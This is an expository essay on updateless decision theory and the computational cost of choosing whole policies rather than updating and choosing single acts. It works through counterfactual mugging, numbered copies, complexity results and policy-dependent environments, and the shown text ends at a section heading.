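# The computational cost of choosing a whole policy instead of updating and choosing an act

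## Policies, observation histories and what updating leaves out

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its acts will lead to, and mostly concerns single acts, such as whether to take a bet or carry an umbrella. A policy assigns an act to every sequence of observations the agent could receive, including the many that will never occur. The number of policies grows very fast with the number of such sequences, so choosing the best policy may take far more computation than waiting to see what happens and then picking an act.

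An updateful agent revises its probabilities in light of what it has observed, then takes the act that is best by the revised probabilities. Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, has the agent follow the policy that is best by the probabilities it held before observing anything. (Of its two versions, UDT1.0 evaluates one act at a time by those original probabilities, and UDT1.1 evaluates whole policies.) The two approaches agree on a large class of ordinary problems. Where they disagree, the updateless agent has to take into account branches that it already knows it is not in.

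### A small tree

Suppose chance determines whether it will rain today. A fallible forecast then reads "wet" or "dry", and an agent who has seen the forecast but not the weather decides whether to carry an umbrella. The decision tree for this problem has four decision points, one for each combination of weather and forecast.

An observation is whatever the agent learns before acting, which here is the forecast. A history is the sequence of observations and the agent's own acts up to a decision point. This problem has two histories, "wet" and "dry", because the agent cannot distinguish a wet forecast before rain from a wet forecast before sunshine. With two possible acts at each history, there are four policies: always carry, never carry, carry only if the forecast is wet, and carry only if it is dry.

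Game theorists use the term "information set" for a set of decision points that a player cannot tell apart, and she has to act the same way at every point in it. Tewolde and colleagues (2024), in *Imperfect-Recall Games*, say that a player has perfect recall if at every information set she remembers which information sets she has passed through and what she did at each. An agent has imperfect recall if she sees a forecast but has forgotten it by noon, when she decides whether to walk home. Perfect recall does not require seeing everything. For example, a poker player cannot see her opponent's cards, but she may remember all of her own cards and bets.

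The prior is the set of probabilities the agent holds before any observation arrives. It might give 0.3 to a wet forecast followed by rain, 0.1 to a wet forecast followed by sun, 0.1 to a dry forecast followed by rain, and 0.5 to a dry forecast followed by sun. Conditioning on the wet forecast removes the two dry-forecast branches and scales up the other two until they sum to one, so the chance of rain becomes 75 percent. If carrying an umbrella lowers utility by 2 units and getting soaked lowers it by 6, then after a wet forecast carrying the umbrella is better, with a loss of 2 against an expected loss of 4.5 for leaving it at home. After a dry forecast the chance of rain is one in six, so leaving it at home is better, with an expected loss of 1 against 2.

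Comparing whole policies by the prior leads to the same acts. The expected loss is 1.4 for following the forecast, 2 for always carrying, 2.4 for never carrying, and 3 for defying the forecast. Following the forecast is therefore ex ante optimal, which means it has the highest expected utility as judged before any observation.

The agreement follows from the algebra. A policy's expected utility under the prior is 0.4 times the value after "wet" plus 0.6 times the value after "dry", with one term per history. An agent that conditions on "wet" drops the second term and divides the first by 0.4. Dividing by a positive number never changes which act is best. Dropping the second term does not change it either, provided that the term is the same whatever the agent does after "wet". The weather example meets that condition because what happens on dry-forecast mornings does not depend on what the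 agent would have done on wet-forecast ones.

### Thirty-one decision points

A longer problem shows how much work the condition saves. At each of five steps the agent takes one of two acts and then sees one of two observations, 0 or 1. The chance of each observation depends on the observations so far and on the act just taken, and the utility depends on the completed sequence of five observations. A decision point then corresponds to a sequence of zero to four observations, and there are 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 of them. (If earlier acts mattered in ways that the observations did not reveal, the tree would have to branch on acts too and would have 341 points. The reasoning would be the same.)

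A policy fixes one of two acts at each of the 31 points, so there are 2^31 policies, or 2,147,483,648. Nobody needs to examine them all. Backward induction starts at the end, with the 16 points where only one act remains. At each it compares the two acts, keeps the better one and records its expected utility as the value of that point. It then moves up to the 8 points before those, where the values just recorded stand in for everything that comes later, and so on to the root. In symbols, with h0 for the history h followed by observation 0, and h1 likewise:

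V(h) = the larger, over the two acts a, of P(0 | h, a) · V(h0) + P(1 | h, a) · V(h1)

where V of a completed sequence is simply its utility. The procedure takes 31 comparisons, one per point.

None of the two billion alternatives has higher expected utility than the policy that backward induction finds, because any policy can be turned into that one without lowering its expected utility. Replacing a policy's act at one of the 16 last points with the locally better act changes only the term for that point, so the total cannot fall. Repeating this at the other last points, then at the 8 points above them, and so on upwards, produces the backward-induction policy after at most 31 replacements.

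An agent that starts calculating after making some observations has less to compute. The counts below include the point the agent has already reached.

| Observations received | Decision points remaining | Policies for the remainder |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 2,147,483,648 |
| 1 | 15 | 32,768 |
| 2 | 7 | 128 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 |

Each observation removes slightly more than half of the points and reduces the number of policies to less than the square root of what it was. An updateless agent in the same environment can make the same saving. It can reason that the value below the history "1" does not depend on any act below the history "0", leave the "0" half of the tree uncomputed, and still act exactly as the best policy specifies. In an ordinary environment the two standards therefore lead to the same acts with the same amount of computation, leaving aside ties and histories to which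 the prior gives no probability.

### Counterfactual mugging

The best-known problem in which the two standards part comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, an honest being that predicts people's choices reliably, flips a fair coin. On tails it asks the agent for $10. On heads it gives the agent $100, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid the $10 on tails. The agent first hears of the arrangement after the coin has landed tails. (Nesov's own stakes were $100 and $10,000.)

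Under the prior, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × (−$10) + 0.5 × $100 = $45, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of $0. After updating on tails, paying is worth −$10 and refusing is still worth $0. So the updateless agent pays and the updateful agent refuses.

The act at tails now appears in both terms of the sum over histories. An agent that conditions on tails still deletes the heads term, which here is worth $50 if the policy is to pay and zero if the policy is to refuse. Backward induction fails for the same reason. At the tails point, it compares −$10 with $0 and selects "refuse", ignoring the effect on the heads branch. Two histories are linked if the act at one affects events or payoffs at the other. An environment is policy-dependent if it contains linked histories, whether because of a predictor or for some other reason.

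Nesov rules out the easy ways to reconcile the two standards. Someone who knew of the game in advance could sign a contract with a third party to forfeit $1,000 if they refused to pay, but Omega announces the game too late for that. The agent will also never meet Omega again, so it gains no reputation by paying.

The remaining disagreement is over whether a good reason before the toss is still a reason after it. One commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* would have accepted the deal while the chances were even, but wrote, "Now that they're 1 and 0, I have no reason to agree." Others answered that a rational agent should not need the contract, because it should do in a situation whatever it would have committed itself to do there. The idea is slightly older than Nesov's post. The same comments quote the philosopher Kenny Easwaran, who in 2007 reported a proposal by Josh von Korff, then a physics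 student at Berkeley, that an agent should plan all its future decisions to maximise expected utility as judged when it makes the plan, and then stick to it. Von Korff's example was a traveller in ancient Greece who each day meets either a beggar or a god.

Another objection in that discussion bears more directly on computation. Suppose there is also a being called No-mega, which gives $100 to exactly those people who would have refused Omega. Let p be the probability of meeting No-mega instead of Omega. A policy of paying Omega is then worth $45 × (1 − p) and refusing is worth $100 × p, so paying is better only if p is below 9/29, or about 31 percent. An updateless agent needs to know p, along with the corresponding probability for any other being whose behaviour depends on how the agent would treat Omega, while an agent that conditions on having met Omega can ignore these probabilities.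 Defenders of paying replied that Omega is a given in the problem and No-mega is not. This is a fair reading of the thought experiment, but it does not help an agent that has to draw up its own list of possibilities.

The case separates the two standards only if the agent is sure that the coin really landed tails. If Omega predicts by running a copy of the agent that also seems to see tails, the agent cannot tell whether it is the original or the copy. The two decision points then fall into one information set, and conditioning rules out neither branch, so an updateful agent may also have reason to pay. But a predictor does not have to run a copy. One commenter noted that Omega might only need to check which decision theory the agent follows.

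### Two measures of difficulty

Thirty-one comparisons are trivial, but whether backward induction is efficient in general depends on what we measure its work against. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* illustrates this with trial division, which factors a number x by dividing it by each smaller number in turn. The work grows in proportion to x, but measured against the number of binary digits in x, it doubles with each digit added. Sixty binary digits are enough to write a number larger than the age of the universe in seconds.

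Decision trees are similar. One can describe the five-step problem by listing all 31 points with their probabilities, or one can state a rule that generates the probabilities and add that there are five steps. Measured against the written-out tree, backward induction is as cheap as anyone could ask, at one comparison per point. Measured against the rule it can be hopeless. With sixty steps the tree has about 10^18 points, and a machine making a billion comparisons a second would need 36 years. With a hundred steps it would need some forty trillion years, though the rule is hardly any longer. (The number of policies is worse still, since it is exponential in the number of points.)

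Complexity theorists sort yes-or-no problems into classes by how the cost grows with the length of the input. For policies the usual question is whether any policy has an expected utility of at least some target t. Four classes matter most here:

- P contains the problems that a program can decide in a number of steps polynomial in the length of the input.
- NP contains the problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a program can check in polynomial time, however long the certificate takes to find.
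- PSPACE contains the problems that a program can decide with a polynomial amount of memory, with no separate limit on time.
- NEXP contains the problems in which every "yes" has a certificate that a program can check in exponential time. The certificate may itself be exponentially long, as a written-out policy often is.

A problem is hard for a class if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in the class, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Mathematicians have proved that NEXP contains problems outside P. They have no such proof for NP, although most computer scientists expect one. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported that the question was still open on 28 November 2026. An NP-hard problem is therefore intractable unless P equals NP.

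Results on planning show how much the choice of measure can affect conclusions about computational difficulty. In a Markov decision process, the agent always sees the current state, which contains all the past information relevant to the future, so many histories can be treated as one state. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, note that dynamic programming, which includes backward induction, solves such problems in polynomial time when the number of steps is finite. They show that the problem becomes PSPACE-complete if the agent only partly observes the state. The agent must then rely on its history of observations, and a problem with few states can have an enormous number of possible histories.

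The table of states may itself be too long to write out. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* (Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 1998) uses the example of building a sand castle, where two yes-or-no facts (whether there is a moat and whether there is a castle) give four states. Thirty such facts would give more than a billion. Deciding whether a good enough plan exists is P-complete when the input lists every state. If the input lists only the facts and how acts affect them, the problem is PSPACE-complete for plans of polynomially bounded depth. Without that bound, it is complete for EXP, the class of problems decidable in exponential time, and so provably outside P. Writing down the plan may then take exponential space.

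Finding an optimal policy can be hard even when the whole problem is written out. In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde and colleagues (2023) measure difficulty relative to the size of the game as written. Finding an ex ante optimal policy takes polynomial time with perfect recall, a result they credit to Koller and Megiddo, but is NP-hard with imperfect recall.

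Choosing a policy becomes hard when one act has to serve in many branches, as a construction by Littman and colleagues shows. It starts with a logical formula made up of clauses, each of which is satisfied if at least one of its variables has the right value. A clause is then picked at random. The agent goes through the variables in order, declaring each true or false, and reaches the goal if some declaration satisfies the chosen clause. This is easy if the agent sees the clause, but if it must follow the same sequence of acts for every clause, it is certain to succeed only if its declarations satisfy all the clauses at once. Deciding whether such declarations exist is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-complete problem.

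## Two copies given different numbers: choosing an answer or choosing a whole policy

UDT1.0, the first version of updateless decision theory, compares individual acts rather than whole policies. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009) describes an agent that knows its own program, S, and receives an input X made up of all its memories and current perceptions. X is therefore a history, and an output is an act. The agent also has a list of programs that might describe the world, some of which run S as a subroutine. For each output Y it could return on X, it estimates how those programs would run if it did, and it returns the output with the highest expected utility.

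The estimates come from a subroutine Dai calls a "mathematical intuition", which assigns probabilities to logical consequences the agent cannot fully work out. Dai did not specify how to build one.

An agent following this rule pays in counterfactual mugging because it considers every place in the world program where its answer to Omega's request makes a difference, including Omega's prediction in the branch where the coin lands the other way. The agent can ignore any program that neither runs S on X nor depends on the answer in some other way, without setting that program's probability to zero and rescaling the rest.

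Dai's post also has an example in which the rule reproduces ordinary Bayesian prediction. Someone draws balls one at a time from an urn that holds five red and five white. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the ball will be red, and it earns a logarithmic score, which rewards accurate probabilities. The agent can deduce that the best answer is always the fraction of the remaining balls that are red. Dai suggests it could instead generate random functions from histories to predictions, compute the average score of each, and keep the best. This method searches over whole policies, although the rule as stated chooses only one output for the current input.

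### The numbered copies

In February 2010, Dai found a problem where choosing each output separately does not produce the best complete function from inputs to outputs. He had assumed that it would, so he had often explained what an updateless agent would do by finding the best complete function.

Omega tells you that it has just copied you and numbered the copies 1 and 2. Your number is 1. You must choose A or B without communicating with the other copy. If the two of you choose different letters, each gets $10. Otherwise, neither gets anything.

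A UDT1.0 agent that receives the input "1" has to estimate what its answer implies about the answer the same program gives to "2". Suppose it believes that answering A implies that the other copy also answers A. By symmetry, the same holds for B. Both answers then appear to be worth nothing, so the agent has no reason to prefer either, and if the copies do answer alike, they get nothing.

Suppose instead that the agent believes giving either answer implies that the other copy gives the opposite one. Each answer then appears to be worth $10, so the agent is indifferent and may as well say A. But the other copy reasons the same way and also says A, so they get nothing again.

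Several commenters pointed out to Dai that people solve this problem easily. He replied that his question was whether an algorithm could find the solution solely by considering how its own answers are correlated, because he hoped to use the same algorithm for every other decision problem.

### Four maps

In Dai's repair, UDT1.1, the agent first ignores its input. It lists every map from inputs to outputs that it could implement, estimates the consequences of implementing each one, and selects the best. It then looks up what that map prescribes for the input it received.

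There are four maps from two inputs to two outputs. Two of them give the copies different letters, and these are equally good, so the agent needs a rule for breaking ties, such as taking the first in the list. Under UDT1.0 the copies failed because they both broke a tie in favour of the same letter. Under UDT1.1 the tie is between maps, so breaking it the same way gives both copies the same map, which assigns them different letters.

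McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, states both rules formally. Let E be a complete record of how all the world programs run, and U(E) its utility. For UDT1.0, M(X, Y, E) is the probability that E would be the record if the agent returned Y on input X. The agent returns the Y that maximises

EU_X(Y) = Σ_E M(X, Y, E) · U(E)

For UDT1.1, M takes a whole map f in place of the pair X and Y. The agent finds the f that maximises

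EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) · U(E)

and then returns f(X). The input X appears nowhere in the sum for UDT1.1.

In a variant with a coin, UDT1.0 can fail in another way. Omega tosses a fair coin, tells the agent how it landed, and asks it to name either $10 or $20. Omega also predicts which sum the agent would have named if the coin had landed the other way. The agent receives the sum it named if its answer matches the prediction, and nothing otherwise.

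Suppose the coin lands heads and the agent, using its mathematical intuition, treats its answer on tails as settled at $10. Naming $10 would then earn $10 and naming $20 would earn nothing, so it names $10. On tails it reasons the same way about its answer on heads. The agent therefore collects $10 when it could have had $20. This pair of answers is a local equilibrium, meaning that changing the answer at only one information set would not improve the result.

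In the table, A and B are the letters in the numbered-copies problem, and stand for $10 and $20 in the coin problem.

| Answer to "1" or "heads" | Answer to "2" or "tails" | Numbered copies: each gets | Coin problem: agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 | $10 |
| B | B | $0 | $20 |
| A | B | $10 | $0 |
| B | A | $10 | $0 |

A UDT1.1 agent picks the best row in each column. A UDT1.0 agent would also get the $20 if it assumed that its two selves always answer alike, because it would then compare $10 with $20. In the numbered-copies problem, that assumption makes both answers look worthless.

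### Supplying the right beliefs

UDT1.0 does not specify what the mathematical intuition should believe. In a 2010 discussion of McAllister's write-up, two people argued that this leaves room for a solution. Vladimir Nesov thought Dai's mistake was the appeal to symmetry. He argued that because the inputs "1" and "2" are different, the consequences of answering A to one of them need not mirror those of answering B. Dai replied that some part of the algorithm would then have to treat the two cases differently, and that he could find nothing in UDT1.0 that did.

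McAllister answered by describing beliefs that let the copies follow UDT1.0 exactly and get paid. Copy 1 is certain that the other copy will say B whatever copy 1 says, and copy 2 is certain that the other copy will say A whatever copy 2 says. Copy 1 therefore says A, copy 2 says B, and both get paid.

Nesov called this cheating, since by choosing an agent's beliefs to suit the problem one can make it do anything, including the worst thing available. McAllister then tried to reach the same beliefs from general conditions that do not mention which answers win:

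- The agent is certain what would follow from each of its possible answers.
- It receives the utility that it expects.
- If someone altered one copy's answer and left everything else alone, the result would be what that copy had predicted for the altered answer.

McAllister checked each case and found that only winning beliefs survive. The belief that both copies answer alike fails because an agent that holds it expects no payment, but the other copy, if it satisfies the conditions, gives the opposite letter and both get paid. The belief that they always answer differently fails when one answer is altered, because the other copy's letter would not change.

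Dai was not sure that this met Nesov's objection, and asked whether the method could be extended to players with different preferences. McAllister was not optimistic that the conditions would suffice in general. The coin problem supports this doubt, because an agent that is certain its other self would name $10, whatever it names now, satisfies all three conditions and ends up with $10. The conditions guarantee that each answer is a best reply to the other, which is enough when every such pair is also the best pair.

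### A game among one's selves

*UDT1.01*, the opening post of a 2024 series about an updateless rule that picks one action at a time, follows standard game theory in treating the agent in each possible situation as a separate player in one large game. Updateless players all have the same utility function because each cares about every branch. If they updated, each would care only about its own branch, and their interests would diverge.

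A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player can gain by deviating alone. In a game with common payoffs, the best policy must be an equilibrium, since any deviation that helped one player would help them all and produce a better policy. The converse fails, as naming $10 on both sides of the coin shows. Demski (2019), in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, writes that UDT1.1 often gives the same result as UDT1.0 but "ensures that the agent can hunt stag with itself". (In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, and each is tempted to settle for a hare because the other might.)

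*UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* (cousin_it, 2018) argues that if everyone in a common-payoff game follows the equilibrium with the highest expected utility, and keeps to it however their beliefs change during play, no one has a reason to deviate. The usual self-referential versions of updateless decision theory require a player to prove theorems about how the other players think, but a player can adopt this rule without doing so. One commenter noted that the rule may be a poor choice if the other players have settled on something else. The rule also does not cover the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the players value the same outcome differently.

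That post led to a dispute over what UDT1.1 adds. Another commenter saw it as a method of equilibrium selection, which picks the best of several stable arrangements where UDT1.0 might get stuck in a poor one. cousin_it argued that it lets the agent reach equilibria that UDT1.0 cannot. He supported this with two games in which Alice and Bob sit in separate rooms, each with two numbered buttons.

In one game, Alice and Bob win $100 if both press button 1, $200 if both press button 2, and nothing if they press different buttons. The game has two equilibria, but cousin_it thinks UDT1.0 is good enough. He means a version of the theory in which the agent looks for proofs about what its acts lead to. Alice and Bob receive the same input, so the agent can prove that if every instance of itself with that input presses button 2, the prize is $200.

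In the other game, the experimenter tells each player which button to press, and the instructions may differ. They win $500 if both obey, $100 if only one does, and nothing if neither does. The only equilibrium is for both to obey. But an agent told to press button 1 cannot easily prove what it would win by obeying, because the prize also depends on the other player, who may have been told something different. A UDT1.1 agent can prove that the policy "press whichever button you are told to" wins $500.

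The commenter was not persuaded by either game. They argued that UDT1.0 succeeds in the buttons game only because of assumptions about how Alice's and Bob's choices are correlated. In the instructions game, they said, obeying is better whatever the other player does, so an agent with ordinary probabilistic beliefs would obey unless it thought that obeying made the other player less likely to obey. cousin_it accepted that the distinction might become less clear once agents rely on probabilities instead of proofs, and said that only a formal account of mathematical intuition could settle the question.

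Both descriptions seem right for the kind of agent each side had in mind. The payoffs in the buttons game are ten times those in the coin problem, but the two selves in the coin problem receive different inputs. A proof-seeking UDT1.0 agent that hears "heads" would have trouble proving anything about its winnings. One with probabilistic beliefs would reach an answer, but it might be the inferior one. UDT1.1 also does more than break ties. cousin_it pointed out that if the numbered copies both preferred copy 1 choosing A and copy 2 choosing B over the reverse, there would be no tie, but the proof-seeking UDT1.0 agent would still fail.

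### Choosing a program to become

UDT1.1 works because its designer has told the agent to ignore its input until the end. Dai tried to do without that instruction in a 2011 email, which he later reposted in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*. A UDT2 agent chooses a program to turn itself into, rather than an output or a map. It also chooses when to do so, since other agents may respond to how long it thinks. It periodically interrupts its reasoning to consider what would follow if, on its present input, it became program T at that moment. One candidate for T is a program that keeps thinking and considers the question again later.

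In the numbered-copies problem, both copies could become the program "return A if the input is 1, otherwise return B". Each copy knows its number when it chooses, so it needs to believe that its choice of program is positively correlated with the other copy's. Dai thought this belief was reasonable. Believing that both copies choose alike made UDT1.0 fail, because choosing alike meant giving the same letter. The belief works here because one program can give different letters for different inputs. However, when Dai reposted the email, he wrote that he was "not very happy with it".

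### The length of the list

Both repairs increase the number of options the agent has to compare. Demski notes that deciding on a single action is much easier than deciding on a whole policy. With two acts to choose from, each additional input doubles the number of maps. McAllister points out one advantage of UDT1.1, which is that an agent able to remember the best map never has to repeat the calculation. But an agent preparing its answers in advance for the 31 decision points of the five-step problem would evaluate 62 outputs under UDT1.0 and more than two billion maps under UDT1.1.

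In the 2010 discussion, McAllister also worried that an agent that cannot put a limit on its future memories has infinitely many maps to consider, and perhaps no best one. Nesov answered that the rule defines what makes a decision optimal but does not provide a method for computing one. An agent could use an approximation that improves with more time.

An agent choosing a whole policy can sometimes find the best one exactly instead of approximating it. Dai's urn allows 671 different histories before a draw, so even if the agent could only guess "red" or "white", there would be about 10^202 maps from histories to guesses. The agent can still find the best map by choosing a guess for each history separately, because the histories are not linked. The numbered copies cannot divide their problem this way, because whether A is a good answer to "1" depends entirely on the answer to "2".

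## An environment that reads the whole policy: the cost in the worst case

In counterfactual mugging, the outcome in one branch depends on a single act in another. A more capable predictor could respond to what the agent would do at every possible history. The pseudonymous Diffractor, whose 2024 series opens with *UDT1.01*, used such an environment to work out how much computation UDT1.1 needs when nothing limits what the environment may depend on.

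### The policy as an input

Let O be the set of possible observations, A the set of acts and n the number of steps. A history here is a sequence of fewer than n observations. It can leave out the agent's acts because the policy determines them. A policy π assigns an act π(h) to each history h. The environment is a function e that takes the current history and the whole of π, and returns a probability for each next observation. Each complete sequence of n observations has a utility between 0 and 1.

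The five-step problem with 31 decision points is the special case in which e uses only h and π(h). In counterfactual mugging, the first observation is the result of the coin flip, and after heads, e uses the act that π prescribes after tails.

The probability of a complete sequence z is the product of the probabilities of its n observations, so the expected utility of a policy is

EU(π) = Σ_z e(z1 | start, π) · e(z2 | z1, π) · … · e(zn | z1…zn−1, π) · U(z)

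The naive way to carry out UDT1.1 is to compute this sum for every policy.

Over n steps there are 1 + |O| + |O|² + … + |O|^(n−1) histories, where |O| is the number of possible observations, and a policy assigns one of |A| acts to each history. Diffractor rounds the number of histories up to |O|^n and estimates the running time as about |A|^(|O|^n) · T(n), where T(n) is the time needed to evaluate one policy. With two acts, two observations and ten steps, evaluating one policy means adding up only 1,024 terms, but there are 1,023 histories and so 2^1023 policies, or about 9 × 10^307. At a billion policies a second, evaluating them all would take about 3 × 10^291 years. An eleventh step would square the number of policies and then double it. This growth is called double-exponential because the exponent grows exponentially with the number of steps.

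### One policy that pays

The cost of the naive search would be a weak argument against UDT1.1 if a cleverer search could replace it. Diffractor thinks none can without further assumptions, because an environment could give a good outcome if the agent follows one exact policy, π*, at every conceivable history, and a terrible outcome otherwise. In this environment, the first observation is 1 if the agent's policy π equals π* and 0 if not, and the utility is 1 for every sequence that starts with 1 and 0 for the rest. An agent whose policy differs from π* at a single history gets utility 0, even if it would never have reached that history.

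Suppose a search proposes policies one at a time and learns the expected utility of each. A wrong proposal returns 0, which rules out that policy and gives no information about the others. Whatever order the search follows, π* could be the last policy it tests. If π* is equally likely to be any of N policies, a search that never repeats itself needs (N + 1)/2 tests on average to find it. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) gives this figure for all "needle-in-a-haystack" functions, which are 0 at every point except one. For the ten-step problem, the average is about 2^1022 tests.

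Improving a policy one act at a time does not help. Changing an act raises the expected utility only if it is the one act where the policy differs from π*, which is true of just 1,023 policies. All the others are local equilibria, and all of them except π* have zero expected utility.

This limit applies to searches that only test policies. An agent that can read a description of the environment may find π* written in it. For example, if the rule is "reward only an agent that always takes act 0", the agent can identify π* without searching.

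### The size of the problem statement

Most environments of this type have no such short rule. A table that fully specifies such an environment has to give a probability for every combination of a history and a policy. The counts below are for two acts and two observations, so each combination needs only one probability.

| Steps | Histories | Policies | Probabilities in an ordinary environment | Probabilities if the whole policy matters |
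|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 24 |
| 3 | 7 | 128 | 14 | 896 |
| 5 | 31 | 2.1 × 10^9 | 62 | 6.7 × 10^10 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 9.0 × 10^307 | 2,046 | 9.2 × 10^310 |

UDT1.1 is efficient when measured against the last column, since testing every policy takes only a little longer than reading the table. But no agent could ever have such a table. Diffractor remarks that UDT1.1, although "updateless", depends on a vast amount of data about its environment, and that the usual problem descriptions include this data from the start with no explanation of where it came from.

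*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both the enumeration and the supplied data on a small scale. It implements an agent that ranks policies by their worst-case value over a set of hypotheses, and tests it on Newcomb's problem. The agent takes either an opaque box alone or that box plus a transparent one containing $1. The opaque box contains $10 if a predictor expected the agent to take it alone, and is otherwise empty. A policy in this problem is a probability of taking the opaque box alone. The agent divides the range of probabilities into a finite list and evaluates every entry at every step. It correctly takes one box when the predictor's accuracy is above 55 percent and two when it is below.

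The agent knows all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it has nothing to learn in this experiment. Aryal and colleagues also restrict their agent to problems in which the state doesn't change. A list of eleven probabilities is short when there is one decision, but eleven options at each of 31 decision points would give about 2 × 10^32 policies.

Learning the value of each act from experience would avoid the list, but in such environments it can lead to the wrong policy. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) showed that such learners can converge only to ratifiable policies, meaning policies whose acts are all optimal given the policy itself. With a perfect predictor, always taking the opaque box alone earns $10 and always taking both earns $1. The better policy is not ratifiable, because under it the opaque box contains $10 and taking both boxes would earn $11.

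### Restricting the class

Diffractor concludes that an agent can learn to do well only if something first narrows the class of environments. Diffractor compares this to learning an unknown yes-or-no property of strings of n bits. If the property could be anything, the learner needs about as much data as a full list of the answers for every string, but the amount may grow only polynomially with n if the property belongs to a suitably small class. Policy-dependent environments are a far richer class than yes-or-no properties.

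The "no free lunch" theorems in optimisation, in their original form, show that if every function is equally likely, all search methods that avoid repetition do equally well on average. They apply directly here, because any function f from policies to numbers between 0 and 1 is the expected utility in some environment. For example, the first observation can be 1 with probability f(π), with utility depending only on that observation. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, explain that all methods do equally well over a narrower set of functions exactly when the functions are equally likely and the set is closed under permutation, meaning that reshuffling which policy gets which value always gives another function in the set. They argue that the classes that matter in practice are unlikely to be closed in this way, but the set of exact-policy environments,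 with one for each possible π*, is closed under permutation.

An updateless agent already has a prior, and a sensible prior gives little weight to environments with bizarre demands. Diffractor accepts that a prior could restrict the environments in this way, but predicts that any prior with provably good properties will turn out to concentrate on a much smaller, learnable class. On this view, someone still has to restrict the environments by choosing the prior.

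A general preference for simple functions does not remove the need for a long search. Everitt and colleagues consider a prior in which each extra bit in a function's shortest program halves its weight. A needle function has a short program because it only has to state where the needle is. In the ten-step problem that takes about 1,023 bits, one for each act of π*, whereas a typical function on the same policies needs more than 2^1023 bits. They prove that under this prior the expected number of tests still grows in proportion to the number of options, whatever the search method. They caution that the constant of proportionality may be tiny, perhaps 2^−100 for a search program 100 bits long. With that constant, the ten-step problem would still take 2^923 tests.

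A bad prior can also trap an agent that updates. Leike and Hutter study AIXI, an idealised agent that updates over all computable environments and maximises expected reward, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). They construct an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows some chosen policy, and gives zero reward forever once it deviates. As long as the agent follows the policy, its observations fit this environment as well as they fit the normal one, so updating never makes this environment less probable. If the prior gives this environment enough weight, AIXI follows the policy unless it expects very little reward from doing so.

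That environment responds only to what the agent actually does, so an agent willing to risk everything could find out whether the threat was real. An updateless agent may be unable to test a threat this way. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* describes a prior that gives a 50 percent chance of being born in Lizard World instead of on Earth. The lizards richly reward anyone whose policy is to behave updatefully elsewhere. If the reward is large enough, an updateless agent on Earth will refuse counterfactual muggings, and no evidence that it is on Earth will change its decision. A commenter objected that other imaginary worlds might reward the opposite behaviour and cancel the effect. Demski agreed that he had overstated the case, but doubted that everything would cancel.

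### A few linked histories

The familiar thought experiments are much easier than the exact-policy environment because very few acts in them have effects in other branches. Suppose the environment uses the policy only at k linked histories, and otherwise responds just to the current history and the act taken there. The agent can then find the best policy as follows:

1. Choose one combination of acts for the k linked histories and hold it fixed.
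2. Solve the rest of the tree by backward induction, which now works because nothing else the agent does affects other branches.
3. Repeat for every other combination, and keep the policy with the highest expected utility.

Every policy contains exactly one of these combinations, and backward induction finds the best policy for each, so the best of the results is ex ante optimal. There are |A|^k combinations, and the total cost is at most |A|^k times that of an ordinary problem. (An act's effects later in its own branch do not count as links.)

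Counterfactual mugging has one linked history, so it takes two runs, one in which the agent pays after tails and one in which it refuses. The coin problem with $10 and $20 has two linked histories and takes four runs. A ten-step problem with three linked histories takes eight runs and about 8,000 comparisons, instead of 2^1023 evaluations.

The method also works when an act affects whether the agent reaches the history. In a problem called XOR blackmail, a house has a 1 percent chance of termites, which would cost $10,000 to remove. A reliable predictor sends the owner a letter asking for $100 if either the house has termites or the owner would pay on receiving the letter, but not both. Two runs are enough to show that refusing is better. Holding "pay" fixed gives a 99 percent chance of a letter and an expected loss of $199, while holding "refuse" fixed gives an expected loss of $100, all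 from termites.

The cost still grows exponentially with k, and in the exact-policy environment k is the number of histories. A short description of the environment does not always reduce the cost either. Suppose the environment gives a reward only when the acts at the k linked histories, read as true or false, satisfy a given logical formula. Its description is hardly longer than the formula, but deciding whether any policy gets the reward is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete.

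Often the links do not interact, and choosing a policy then takes much less computation. Ten counterfactual muggings with separate coins have ten linked histories, which gives 1,024 combinations. If utility is proportional to money, total utility is the sum of the utilities from each mugging, so the agent can decide each one separately in two runs. Diffractor's later posts rely on a related restriction, local affineness, under which the effect of an act on the next observation does not depend on the agent's acts elsewhere. This reduces the description of an environment from double-exponential to exponential size, and *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea* reduces it to a smaller exponential.

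An agent with a broad prior may not have a small k, because for almost any history, it can imagine some being that cares what it would do there. Demski suggests studying agents under the assumption that such connections between branches are limited, much as learning theorists often assume that an environment has no fatal traps. He adds that a bounded agent can believe in only finitely many specific connections at a time, so it might satisfy the assumption automatically. He also states the main objection, that reality may contain connections the agent has left out.

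How much the agent loses by ignoring these hypotheses depends on how probable they are. Suppose their total prior probability is q, and the agent finds the best policy for the remaining hypotheses. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, that policy's expected utility under the full prior is at most q below the best possible. If q is one in a million, the loss is negligible, though the exactly optimal policy may still be one that obeys the lizards. Demski gives Lizard World a probability of 50 percent, so the bound on the loss is 0.5, which guarantees very little.

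## Two agents who see different things: decentralised planning

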